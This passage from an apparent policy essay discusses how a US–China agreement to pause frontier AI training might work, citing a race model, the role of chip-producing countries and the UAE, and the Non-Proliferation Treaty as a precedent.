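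A model of the race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described by the New Indian Express columnist, partly supports this case. In one version, both powers would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat, so they would have to agree on a way to check on each other. In another, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe enough, but cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. This gives Washington a reason to talk to Beijing about the danger, and it casts doubt on whether tighter export controls would make a pause safer.

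A deal between Washington and Beijing could not work for long without the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies control key steps in making the chips. It would also need the UAE, which is building data centres large enough for frontier training. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the agreed limit by moving to the UAE or another country that had not signed.

The United States and China might also reach a deal that disadvantages other countries. Trump suggested in November that China could have Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He could offer China better access to chips in return for safety commitments while Indonesia and Brazil still needed licences. Indonesia and Brazil would then have to help enforce an agreement that improved access for China, the target of the licences,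 but not for them.

The negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a model for a compromise between the two positions. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, after settling their main differences. Other governments then negotiated changes, including the article that commits members to work towards disarmament. The United States and China could likewise agree on the limit and on how to check each other, and leave benefits, appeals and inspections in other countries open to negotiation. Third countries would have the most influence before signing, while the two powers still needed their customs officers, chip factories and data centres.
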